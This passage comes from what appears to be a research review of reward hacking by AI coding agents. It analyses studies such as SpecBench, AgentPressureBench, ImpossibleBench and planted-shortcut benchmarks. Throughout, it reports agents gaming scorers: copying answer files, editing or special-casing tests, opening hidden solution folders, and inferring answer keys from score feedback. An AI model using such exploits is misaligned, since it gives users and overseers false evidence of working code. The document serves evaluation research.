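Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside SpecBench under human supervision. It scored 97.8% on the visible tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Its developers had used a different test suite, so the compiler can't have been written to game SpecBench's visible tests. Nearly all of the gap came from 61 hidden tests of whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, which the developers' suite did not check. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking extends to human-guided development. A simpler reading is that the gap resulted from this omission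 in the developers' tests.

The search programs could also create a gap between visible and hidden scores. If several versions of a program are equally good, the one with the highest visible score is probably ahead partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the hidden tests. Small test suites make this worse. The SQL database task has 15 visible and 11 hidden tests, so a single hidden test changes the hidden score by about 9 points.

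In the graphics-processor tasks, measurement noise can also hide a real improvement. If a small program takes up 1% of the time needed to train a model, even an infinite speed-up would save only 1% of that time. The study still labels a run as reward hacking when the hidden measure shows no improvement or when the hidden evaluation fails.

A small gap can mislead too. On the C compiler task, programs that did not work at all had a gap of zero.

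A third set of tests would help to separate gaming from inability. Let m be the pass rate on fresh tests of single features, which resemble the visible tests but use different inputs. The gap then splits into two parts:

v − h = (v − m) + (m − h)

The term v − m measures how closely the program is fitted to the particular visible tests, and m − h measures how much its score drops when features have to work together. A lookup table of memorised answers would have m close to zero, so almost the whole gap would fall in v − m. If a database's features worked only separately, m would stay high and the gap would fall in m − h. A large v − m can also come from luck in selecting a version or from an honest fix that is too narrow, so it is a reason to read the code and the log of tool calls rather than proof of an exploit.

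Zhao and colleagues come closest to this in an experiment that added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. On the SQL database the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could connect the features once it had tests that exposed the failures. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agent could not connect the features there even with the added tests.

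Researchers can also test whether an agent could have done better by restarting it from its final files with an explicit instruction to make the features work together. If it succeeds, inability probably doesn't explain the original gap, although the agent may have stopped early. Saved files from earlier rounds give stronger evidence when one of them has a higher hidden score, as in the C compiler run where a lookup table replaced a real compiler.

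Reminders are another possible test of this, since an agent that knows it is gaming could stop when reminded. In the earlier study, the team sometimes asked the model to review its own progress for signs of exploitation. On the graphics-processor tasks, the labelled hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews. With reviews after a random 10%, 15% and 20% of steps, it was 81.6%, 61.5% and 79.9% respectively. The rate dropped only at 15%, so the drop may well be noise.

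The SpecBench gap measures how far a visible score overstates the quality of a program, which makes it useful to anyone who relies on an agent's test report. Researchers need additional evidence to treat it as a measure of the agent's conduct.

### When tests reject correct work

The hidden score can also be wrong because the tests are too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests demanded particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the problem description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults. (Wang and colleagues cite this audit as evidence that the tests pass incorrect solutions, which reverses its finding.)

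In one of these problems, the task is to add support for reading type annotations to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test has run. In another, the original developers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three fixes although the description covers only one.

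This audit covered only the problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgements, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 (34.1%). Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The agents' review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers found it in 9.4%.

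The best model must have passed some broken tasks, because the top score on the public tasks had reached 80.3% and at most 72.6% of them were sound by the lower count. Thin tests explain part of this, but models can also pass an unfair test if they remember the original fix from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning contained a parameter name from the project's release notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

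False rejections do more damage when there are many rounds. Under fail-stop scoring, one unfair test sets every remaining round to zero. If the unfair test is visible, honest work may never pass it, and the agent can raise its score only by writing code for that test. A researcher may count that code as an exploit. An unfair hidden test gives even an honest agent a positive score gap.

A passing reference solution shows that the tests can be passed, but not that they accept other correct solutions. Ding and colleagues therefore wrote a second, different solution for each task, which passed on 132 of the 136 tasks according to their records. Even so, they found 63 graded behaviours that the specifications did not state, and a revision fixed 56 of them. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, advises authors to test outcomes instead of implementations. He describes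 a task about file permissions with two sets of tests. One checked whether the right people could do the right things. The other inspected the permission settings themselves, so it might reject different settings that worked just as well.

### Checklists for benchmark designers

Wang and colleagues turned their eight flaw patterns into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items. These include running the scoring code outside the agent's container, keeping reference answers out of the agent's files, and confirming that an agent that submits empty answers scores zero on every task. The checklist mainly guards against undeserved passes, and no item covers whether the scorer would accept a different correct solution.

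An older checklist with a wider scope, from Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), requires task validity (roughly, an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill in question) and outcome validity (a passing grade means that the agent did the task). The `get_annotation` problem lacks task validity, because an agent with the necessary skill can still fail it. The SWE-bench flaw is a failure of outcome validity. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Zhu and colleagues manually inspected existing benchmarks and found that they overestimated performance by up to 100%.

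Bercovich suggests a trial run in which the prompt includes details of the tests and asks the agent to hack them. His automated version contributed to an audit of five terminal benchmarks, in which over 15% of tasks were exploitable. That is far below BenchJack's near-perfect scores, probably because BenchJack looks for a single flaw that makes a whole benchmark exploitable.

The two guides differ on permissions. Wang and colleagues advise against giving the agent administrator rights by default, while Bercovich prefers unrestricted access so that agents don't waste time on permission errors. The choice matters less for the score under replay grading, because the harness destroys the environment where the agent had those rights, but it still matters for keeping the agent inside the sandbox.

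## Feedback and user pressure between rounds

After the scorer grades a round, researchers must choose how much of the result to tell the agent and how to word it. This feedback can help the agent repair its program. It also indicates whether the user wants a working program or just a higher score.

### What can come back after a round

| Feedback | Honest use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Check the work against the specification | None |
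| Pass or fail | Decide whether to keep working | Guess repeatedly until something passes |
| A score | Compare two versions of the program | Keep any change that raises the score, for whatever reason |
| Test output | Find and fix the fault | Copy the expected answer into the program |
| Error logs | Repair a crash | Learn where the scorer keeps its files |
| A new demand | Extend the program | Neglect older features that the user no longer mentions |
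| Displeasure | Put in more effort | Look for the quickest way to satisfy the user |

Even an overall score can reveal the correct answers. Suppose an agent submits predictions for 200 yes-or-no questions and sees only its accuracy. If it changes one prediction and the accuracy rises by half a percentage point, the new answer is right; if the accuracy falls, the old one was. With enough rounds, the agent could work out the whole answer key without opening the file that contains it.

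Displeasure is different because it contains no information about the program. A user who writes "this still isn't good enough" hasn't told the agent where the fault lies, so any effect on the agent's behaviour must come from what the message implies about the user's wishes.

### How much test output helps

Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StaminaBench*, measured how many requests in a row a coding agent can handle before it fails. The agent first writes a small web server that stores records, such as those of coffee batches and subscriptions. It then receives up to 100 requests, each for several changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new kind of record. After each request, tests hidden from the agent send messages to the running server and check the replies. Seven open-weight models worked through 20 such sequences in several harnesses.

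Without retries, the best combination of model and harness completed an average of 6.2 requests. Sobal and colleagues then allowed two retries per request and returned the test results after each failure, which raised the count by up to 12 times. The model GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness went from 4.5 requests to 57.0.

Retries and information both changed in that comparison, but a further experiment separates them. It kept the two retries and told the agent only that one or more tests had failed. GLM-5 then managed 10.7 requests. So of the 52.5 requests it gained in total, about 6 came from having more attempts and knowing that something was wrong, and the other 46 came from the details. Qwen3.5-122B dropped from 39.4 requests to 2.8 when it lost the details. (The paper describes the benefit of detailed feedback as 6- to 12-fold across all models, although these two cases work out at about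 5 and 14.)

The typical mistakes suggest why detailed failure messages help so much. Agents often let the server accept an empty value in a field when the instructions forbade it. The instructions were in the agent's folder throughout, but agents seemed to follow them less closely as the session grew longer. A detailed failure message names the field, shows the request and gives the reply that the server should have sent, which reminds the agent of the rule it has neglected.

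Sobal and colleagues did not report a search for exploits. Their tests cover the whole specification and the agent can't access them, so passing the tests is nearly the same as doing the task. When passing the tests differs from doing the task, the same kind of feedback can lead an agent away from the task.

### In-context reward hacking

Researchers described this problem in 2024 as in-context reward hacking. Ordinary reward hacking develops during training, when an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. In the in-context form, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses feedback on its earlier attempts in the same conversation to revise its output until the measured score rises without a matching gain in what the user wanted.

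*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated reward hacking with college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a language model graded an essay and wrote comments, and a second copy revised the essay. People with a background in the humanities graded the same essays using the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round.

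A third copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts, and its grades stayed close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge doesn't by itself explain the inflation. The inflation appeared when author and judge had seen the same number of earlier drafts, and became statistically insignificant when they had seen different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. Pan and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which a model that repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging also made them more toxic.

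The essay experiment did not require improper intent, since author and judge could share the same mistaken idea of good writing. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) studied a more deliberate act. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist file so that unfinished work looked finished. After a low-reward attempt, the harness showed the model its reward, prompted it to reflect on how to do better and let it try again.

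GPT-4o-mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 single attempts, but it did so in 2% of the sequences with feedback and reflection. With a single-attempt rate that low, a few extra attempts per sequence could not explain the difference, so the feedback or the reflection must have contributed. The rate reached 97% among the more capable models. These figures are weak evidence of how often feedback corrupts ordinary work, because honest work could not earn a high reward in this task, as McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge.

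Later work moved to coding tasks in which honest progress is possible. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, is the SpecBench team's earlier study in which agents sped up programs for graphics processors. It covers three models in five agent configurations. The agent's visible score improved but the hidden measure did not in 73.8% of the graphics-processor optimisations and 46.8% of those on a second set of algorithm problems. The proportion grew with the number of steps, though luck and measurement noise may account for some of these cases, as in SpecBench.

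The agents in the optimisation study and in StaminaBench received much the same feedback from running their code. The results were a good guide in StaminaBench because the tests covered the specification. In the optimisation study, they came from a proxy for the real goal, and more rounds gave the agents more chances to fit the proxy. Self-reviews in the workshop study lowered the rate on the GPU tasks in only some settings, and they did not consistently lower it on the algorithm problems either.

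Feedback can also be false. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong test results into multi-round programming problems. In their main example, a model's first program passed every correct test, including 16 hidden ones. The harness then reported a failure on a test whose expected answer was wrong. The model changed the program to satisfy that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden ones. Both open-weight and commercial models broke correct programs this way, sometimes by writing the wrong answer directly into the code.

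*COBALT* counts believing a user's incorrect test report as in-context reward hacking. This is weaker evidence about an agent's conduct than an edited checklist, because the agent is being cooperative and may have no way to tell a wrong test from a requirement it has misread.

### The AgentPressureBench pilot

In all of these studies, the feedback was a grade or a comment on the work. Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench, the testbed in *Chasing the Public Score*, to add a user who keeps demanding a better score. They began with a single-file pilot in which the task was to predict people's income bracket from census data. The agent had 600 training examples and 200 public examples for measuring its accuracy. Another 200 private examples, which it never saw, provided the hidden score.

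The agent could read a file containing the correct answers to the public examples, and was told so in the prompt. In each round the agent rewrote its script, the harness ran it, and the simulated user reported the public accuracy, mentioned a target of 95% and asked for higher accuracy. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs of at most 10 rounds.

All 10 runs reached 100% on the public examples, but private accuracy averaged about 81%. One of GPT-5.4's scripts shows how this can happen. It trained a real classifier, then checked whether the file it had to label contained an answer column. It copied that column if there was one and used the classifier otherwise.

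Chen and colleagues conclude that pressure over several rounds can induce such shortcuts. The timing doesn't support this for GPT-5.4, whose first exploit came in round 1.4 on average. Since the earliest possible round is 1, that average over five runs means the agent exploited the answers in its first script in at least three of them, before the user had reported a score, named a target or complained. Claude Opus 4.6 first exploited the answers in round 3.6 on average, usually after several ordinary attempts, so feedback may have played a part there. If so, the target may have been what mattered, because 95% was far above what the ordinary classifiers achieved and the user described every honest result as falling short.

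### 34 tasks and 13 agents

For the main study, Chen and colleagues adapted 34 tasks from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle: 10 with tables, 12 with text and 12 with images. Each task is a small repository with a weak but working program for the agent to improve. The public answers are again in the workspace. In the prompt, the researchers tell the agent this and that a hidden evaluator will score a private set. They also tell it to focus on "improving the benchmark score while respecting the task contract", but do not say whether it may use the public answers.

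Each round after the first opens with a message that gives the latest public score and, if it has not improved, the best so far. A sentence pressuring the agent follows. At the default pressure level, an agent that has just set a new best is told not to settle and that the user needs "another meaningful jump next round!!!" If the program crashed, the message includes the error output. A run lasts at most 30 rounds and stops early if the public score is perfect.

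Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. A run counts as exploitative if the judge, GPT-5.4, found an exploit in at least one of its rounds. (The later discussion of labelling methods covers how well this judge agreed with human reviewers.) By that standard, 403 runs (30.4%) were exploitative, including at least one on every task and at least one by every agent except LLaMA 3.3 70B.

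Chen and colleagues give the total number of exploitative runs as 403 in their abstract and 462 in their conclusion, but their results for each model family fit 403. The rates of 61.0% for 408 GPT runs and 27.3% for 510 Claude runs add up to about 388 exploitative runs. A total of 403 leaves 15 for the 408 runs of DeepSeek R1 and the three LLaMA models, which they say rarely exploited anything, while a total of 462 would leave 74.

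The two main model families exploited the public answers differently. GPT agents copied the answers straight into their predictions in 94.1% of their exploitative rounds. Claude agents trained a model on the answers in 70.8% of theirs, which raises the public score less directly. Copying usually produced a perfect score, which ended the run. This happened in 93.2% of the exploitative GPT runs and 66.9% of the exploitative Claude runs.

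Rates differ widely between models in the same family. GPT-5.4 exploited the answers in 97.1% of its runs and GPT-5.3 Codex in 91.2%. Together with the published rates for Codex and non-Codex models, these figures imply rates of about 41% for GPT-5.2 Codex and 15% for GPT-5.2, which is below the Claude average. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex therefore account for most of the gap between the GPT and Claude families.

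Chen and colleagues also report that more capable agents exploited more. The correlation between the agents' rankings by hidden score and by exploit rate peaked at 0.77 over the first five rounds and was 0.72 over all 30 (1 would mean that the two rankings were identical). With 13 agents, much of this correlation could come from the difference between the four LLaMA and DeepSeek agents, which almost never exploited, and the rest. Weak agents may also exploit less because they fail to write a working exploit. Early exploits lower the correlation, since a run that ends at a perfect public score leaves the agent no time to improve its hidden score. GPT-5.4 ranked only in the middle on capability for this reason.

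### Changing the tone and changing the rule

Two smaller experiments varied the prompts. Both used three tasks and four agents (OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). Each agent ran each task once per prompt setting, so each setting has 12 runs and a single run accounts for 8.3 percentage points.

The first changed the user's tone. At the low level, the user praises improvements and asks politely for more. The most hostile level adds swearing and insults.

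| Pressure | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Mean first exploit round | Hidden-score rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 of 12 | 19.67 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 7 of 12 | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High (default) | 9 of 12 | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Most hostile | 5 of 12 | 12.17 | 0.31 |

On average, the first exploit came more than 15 rounds earlier under high pressure than under low pressure, though the averages depend on how the paper counts runs without an exploit. The most hostile setting broke this pattern, with fewer early exploits than medium pressure. It differed from the high setting by only four runs, which could easily be due to chance, but abuse may also affect agents differently from urgency.

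More user pressure did not improve the agents' work. In the paper's table, the hidden-score rank fell with each increase in pressure, although according to the paper's text it peaked at medium pressure. A likely reason for the decline is that agents under pressure copied the answers early, and the run stopped before they had improved the real model.

The second experiment kept the pressure high and varied what the prompt said about the public answers. With the default wording, all 12 runs were exploitative. With a softer reminder that described the public examples as a held-out test and told the agent to treat their answers as evaluation data "rather than training or tuning data", 9 of 12 runs (75%) were exploitative. With an explicit ban on using the answers for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction, 1 of 12 runs (8.3%) was exploitative.

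Claude Opus 4.6's run on a task about locating characters in old Japanese texts may explain why the softer reminder had so little effect. The agent reread the instruction and decided not to train on the answers. It then copied the answers into its predictions, a shortcut the reminder had not mentioned. Its public score was 1.00 and its hidden score was 0.01. Under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed the same kind of shortcut on a Russian text task, but dropped the idea after rereading the instruction. Its public and hidden scores were both 0.97.

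The drop from 12 runs to one is large enough to take seriously even in so small a sample, and a sentence in the prompt is easy to add. The exact rate under the ban is much less certain, because it would have been zero if that one run had gone differently.

### Pressure, opportunity and permission

A high exploit rate in AgentPressureBench could have at least three causes. The user's demands may lead agents to use the answers, the thirty rounds give them thirty chances to do so, and agents may treat using the answers as allowed.

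The pressure experiment is the best evidence on the first, because it changes the user's tone while keeping the task, the maximum number of rounds and the reported scores the same. But the messages also differ in content. When the score has not improved, the low-pressure user asks for "another clean improvement", which the agent could read as a hint to play fair, and the more demanding users ask for larger gains. The experiment also has no neutral setting in which the agent sees only its score. Even the low-pressure user asks for another improvement every time, so the experiment compares amounts of pressure and can't show how the agent behaves without any.

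Opportunity could explain a good deal of the main result. If an agent has a fixed chance p of exploiting the answers in any one round, its chance of doing so at least once in 30 rounds is

1 − (1 − p)³⁰

With p at 1.2%, this comes to about 30%, the overall rate in the study. If the messages wore agents down, p should rise during the run, and exploits should cluster later than a fixed p would predict. This did not happen for the GPT models. Giving each of the four models its own fixed p, chosen to match its rate over 30 rounds, predicts a mean first exploit round of about 10.2, and the observed mean is 10.16. The timing in the main study therefore gives no reason to believe that pressure builds up, but it doesn't rule this out. Some tasks were probably easier to exploit than others, which would bring the average forward and could hide a rise in p.

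The effect of the explicit ban points to the third source, permission. Under the default prompt, an agent is told to raise a score and that the answers are in the file, but it is not told to avoid using them. Training on them is not obviously wrong, since professional model builders often add their validation data to the training set before they deliver the final version. Copying the answers into the predictions is harder to defend because it can't help on new data. This ambiguity therefore casts more doubt on the Claude rates, where training was the main method, than on the GPT rates.

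The study is inconsistent about whether tuning a model's settings on the public answers counts as an exploit. The judge in the pilot was told to accept it as ordinary practice. In the main study, the program that sorted exploits into types listed it as an exploit, and 9.6% of exploitative rounds carried that label.

A stated rule removes most of this doubt, and breaking one is closer to misconduct than guessing wrongly about an unstated rule. The evidence of agents breaking stated rules is thin, consisting of the one run that ignored the ban and whichever of the nine runs under the softer reminder trained or tuned on the answers.

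Chen and colleagues tested the reminder and the ban only at high pressure, so their results can't show whether more insistent demands would make agents more likely to break a rule. Separating the three sources would require an experiment that varies them in combination. Agents could receive either a bare score or a demanding message, with and without the ban, in enough runs to distinguish a rate of 8% from one of 25%. Another group could make 30 separate first attempts from the original files with no feedback, like the single attempts in McKee-Reid and colleagues' baseline. If those attempts produced as many exploits as a 30-round run, the number of chances would be enough to explain the exploits.

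## Impossible tasks and planted shortcuts

AgentPressureBench put the correct answers next to a task that agents could also do honestly. Researchers can also give agents an opportunity to act improperly by making a task impossible to solve honestly, or by leaving the natural weaknesses of an ordinary task in place.

| Occasion | If the agent exploits it | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | It preferred a passing grade to the specification, provided it understood the conflict | It stopped, reported the problem, kept trying honestly, or attempted an exploit that failed |
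| Planted shortcut | It took the shortcut although an honest route existed, perhaps believing that this was allowed | It declined the shortcut, never found it, or had no need of it |
| Natural weakness | It found and used a fault that nobody had put there for it | It behaved well, missed the fault, or used one that the researchers also missed |

For a planted shortcut, the exploit rate is a product of two rates:

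P(exploit) = P(finds the shortcut) × P(uses it, given that it found it)

*CheatBench* (2026) plants clues in several kinds of task and measures both how many clues models find and how many of those they act on. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and acted on fewer of those they found. Exploit counts alone would have made these older models look more restrained than they were.

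### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes solvable tasks impossible by changing their tests. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter tests from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, so that the tests contradicted the task descriptions. The benchmark contains 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench problems, each in two versions.

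The *one-off* version changes one expected value in a test. In the invented date program, the expected answer for "the first Monday of May 2024" might be changed to 7 May, when the correct date is 6 May. The *conflicting* version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so no ordinary program can pass both.

Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on the developers' original fix and on the unrepaired code, both of which should fail. They discarded the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes for which either version passed. They did not check the LiveCodeBench problems this way because those had no standard solutions.

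The agent can read and edit the tests, although the prompt tells it not to modify them and to prioritise the specification. It can submit up to 10 times and sees which tests failed. An agent that follows these instructions should fail, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as an exploit and can calculate the exploit rate without a judge.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, and all eight models averaged 38%. Rates were much lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

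The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one task, a value had to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped it in a class that compares as equal to any string. Other agents wrote special cases for the test inputs, or counted calls so that a function could return one answer the first time and another the second.

Counting every pass as an exploit is more reliable for the conflicting version than for the one-off version, where an agent may take the altered test for a detail the description left out. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated database settings, and the altered test required the old setting to take precedence when both were present. The agent wrote the code that way and called it backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not determine whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

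A low pass rate is ambiguous too, because an agent that tries to exploit the tests and fails gets the same score as an honest one. This may be why agents exploited the impossible version more often when the original task was easy. On a hard task, an agent may need to understand much of the code before it can cheat.

### Prompts, test access and permission to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. In the loosest, they told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. An agent can't do all of that, so GPT-5's 92% exploit rate under loose wording may partly reflect an impossible instruction. However, the rates of GPT-5 and o3 still exceeded 85% with a second prompt that left out the demand to pass the tests. In the strictest prompt, they told the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not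 change the code to fit the test. GPT-5's rate dropped to 1% and o3's to 33%.

Prompt wording mattered less on SWE-bench. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The main SWE-bench results come from agents with strict instructions against this conduct.

Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored most of the performance on solvable tasks. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but they could still write special cases. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the exploit rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

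In the main experiment, the agent had to keep working after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues also tested a version in which it could end the run by submitting a phrase that asks for human intervention. GPT-5's exploit rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Some of this drop occurs because an agent that ends the run has no further chance to exploit anything. But the 54% was measured when GPT-5 didn't have this option, so it is a poor estimate of what the model would do if it could ask a human to intervene.

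### Newer models on contradictory tests

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on ImpossibleBench, with 100 samples per model. The four models exploited 78–100% of the impossible tasks.

*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports a wider range for Claude models on the same benchmark. Among runs that finished, the exploit rate was 22% for Fable 5, 30% for Sonnet 5, 60% for Opus 4.8 and 88% for Opus 4.7. When the agents had notes from earlier, harmless sessions, the rate rose to 34% for Fable 5, 49% for Sonnet 5 and 95% for Opus 4.8. This suggests that persistent state in multi-round testbeds can make exploits more likely even when nothing in it is improper.

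A third study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), found a sharp split between model families. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never exploited a contradictory test in 240 runs, and they reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the contradictory test in 103 of 120 runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in all 120. The tasks and prompts differ from those of ImpossibleBench, so the difference between Opus 5.5's zero rate and Opus 5's high rate doesn't show that Claude models improved.

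The same study also asked models what they would do in 200 written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut every time, but took it in 86% of the coding runs. Across the models and levels of pressure, how willing models said they were to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they took them (a rank correlation of 0.30, which could easily be chance).

### Planted files with automatic records

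When researchers plant a shortcut, the agent can still complete the task honestly, and a program can record any use of the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text-based games such as Wordle and planted four kinds of shortcut: a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's source code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent reads. The surrounding program checks every action and flags any use of a shortcut.

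Twelve models played sequences of three games, and a sequence counted as exploitative if the agent used the shortcut at least once. On average, models exploited the bug in 34.8% of sequences, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, opened the solution file in 12.7% and tried to influence the opponent in 3.8%. A model's rate on one shortcut poorly predicted its rate on another. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences.

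Three models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games. Once a model had opened the solution file, it almost always did so again. Roth and colleagues cite this repetition as evidence that the exploits were deliberate, along with reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them. The repetition is weaker evidence than the reasoning, because an agent that thought it was allowed to use the file would also reopen it. The standard prompt gave the rules of the game but did not specify which files the agent could open.

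The Terminal-Bench version applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. The researchers add a folder called `admin/` that contains the task's reference solution and tests, and a monitoring program logs any access to these files as it happens. Five agents attempted the tasks under five prompts. These are the percentages of runs in which they accessed the planted files:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Possible information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read `admin/` |
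|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of percentages the most realistic, because someone deploying an agent can tell it not to cheat but doesn't know which weaknesses it will find. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models, but Gemini's rate went up.

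The first column is weaker evidence of misconduct. The README text reproduced in the paper only explains that the folder holds reference solutions and tests, though the paper describes it as a sign that agents should not explore the folder. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, matched its program to them, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. That run is logged as an exploit, as are the 14 runs in which Gemini read a folder that it had been told in the prompt not to read. After running the solution script, GLM-5.2 argued that the same ban covered reading the files but not running them.

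The log also misses any exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

Agents used the planted files more on harder tasks, which is the opposite of the ImpossibleBench result. The effort cheating takes may explain both results. Opening a planted file takes the same effort however hard the task is, so it saves more work on a hard one. In ImpossibleBench, the agent has to build a working exploit, which probably gets harder as the code does.

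Models also rank differently on the two benchmarks. Of the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on both, GLM-5.2 opened planted files most often and exploited impossible tests least often. On EvilGenie, a third benchmark made up of exploitable programming problems, all four had exploitation rates of 2% or less. So a model's rate for one kind of opportunity can't be used as a measure of its general tendency to exploit scorers.

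### Weaknesses left in place

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that can be solved honestly, and reports adding no deliberate exploits. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged datasets. Scoring scripts and related data are left where the agent can read them, which is a common but careless practice. In one log-search task, o3 listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions didn't mention, and copied them. This took two tool calls, while the honest route takes about eight. Thaman built the tasks and chose the folders' contents, so the benchmark is closer to a planted design than its description suggests.

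Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same weaknesses, in which a successful honest run took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the weaknesses more often in these versions. The rate rose to 19.6% for o3 and 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

Some tasks stand alone and others form chains of two to seven, in which each task needs the output of the one before. The exploit rate rose sharply in five-task chains, to an average of 8.1%. Thaman explains this by noting that the fifth task is the first one graded on criteria the agent can't check for itself. That is plausible, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so 8.1% is about five of the 65 five-task chains across all the models. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to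 exploit something.

The paper reports exploit rates as low as 0.3%, which are hard to reconcile with its sample sizes. By its description, each model has about 70 observations for each kind of work, so a single exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%.

Putting the scoring files out of reach and checking each step more strictly cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The models had not changed, so the rate fell because the agents had fewer opportunities to exploit the environment, not because they were less inclined to.

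Without changing any task, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that opportunity had a large effect on how often agents exploited the evaluation. They gave 17 models one session on each of 38 research tasks. The prompt asked the agent to reach a passing score and neither suggested nor forbade exploits. On 18 tasks, the agent had to build a specific piece of software, which the paper calls a kernel. The other 20 were open-ended research tasks, where the agent could make claims that left little trace in code. Agents exploited the evaluation in 30.5% of the open-ended runs and 2.9% of the kernel runs.

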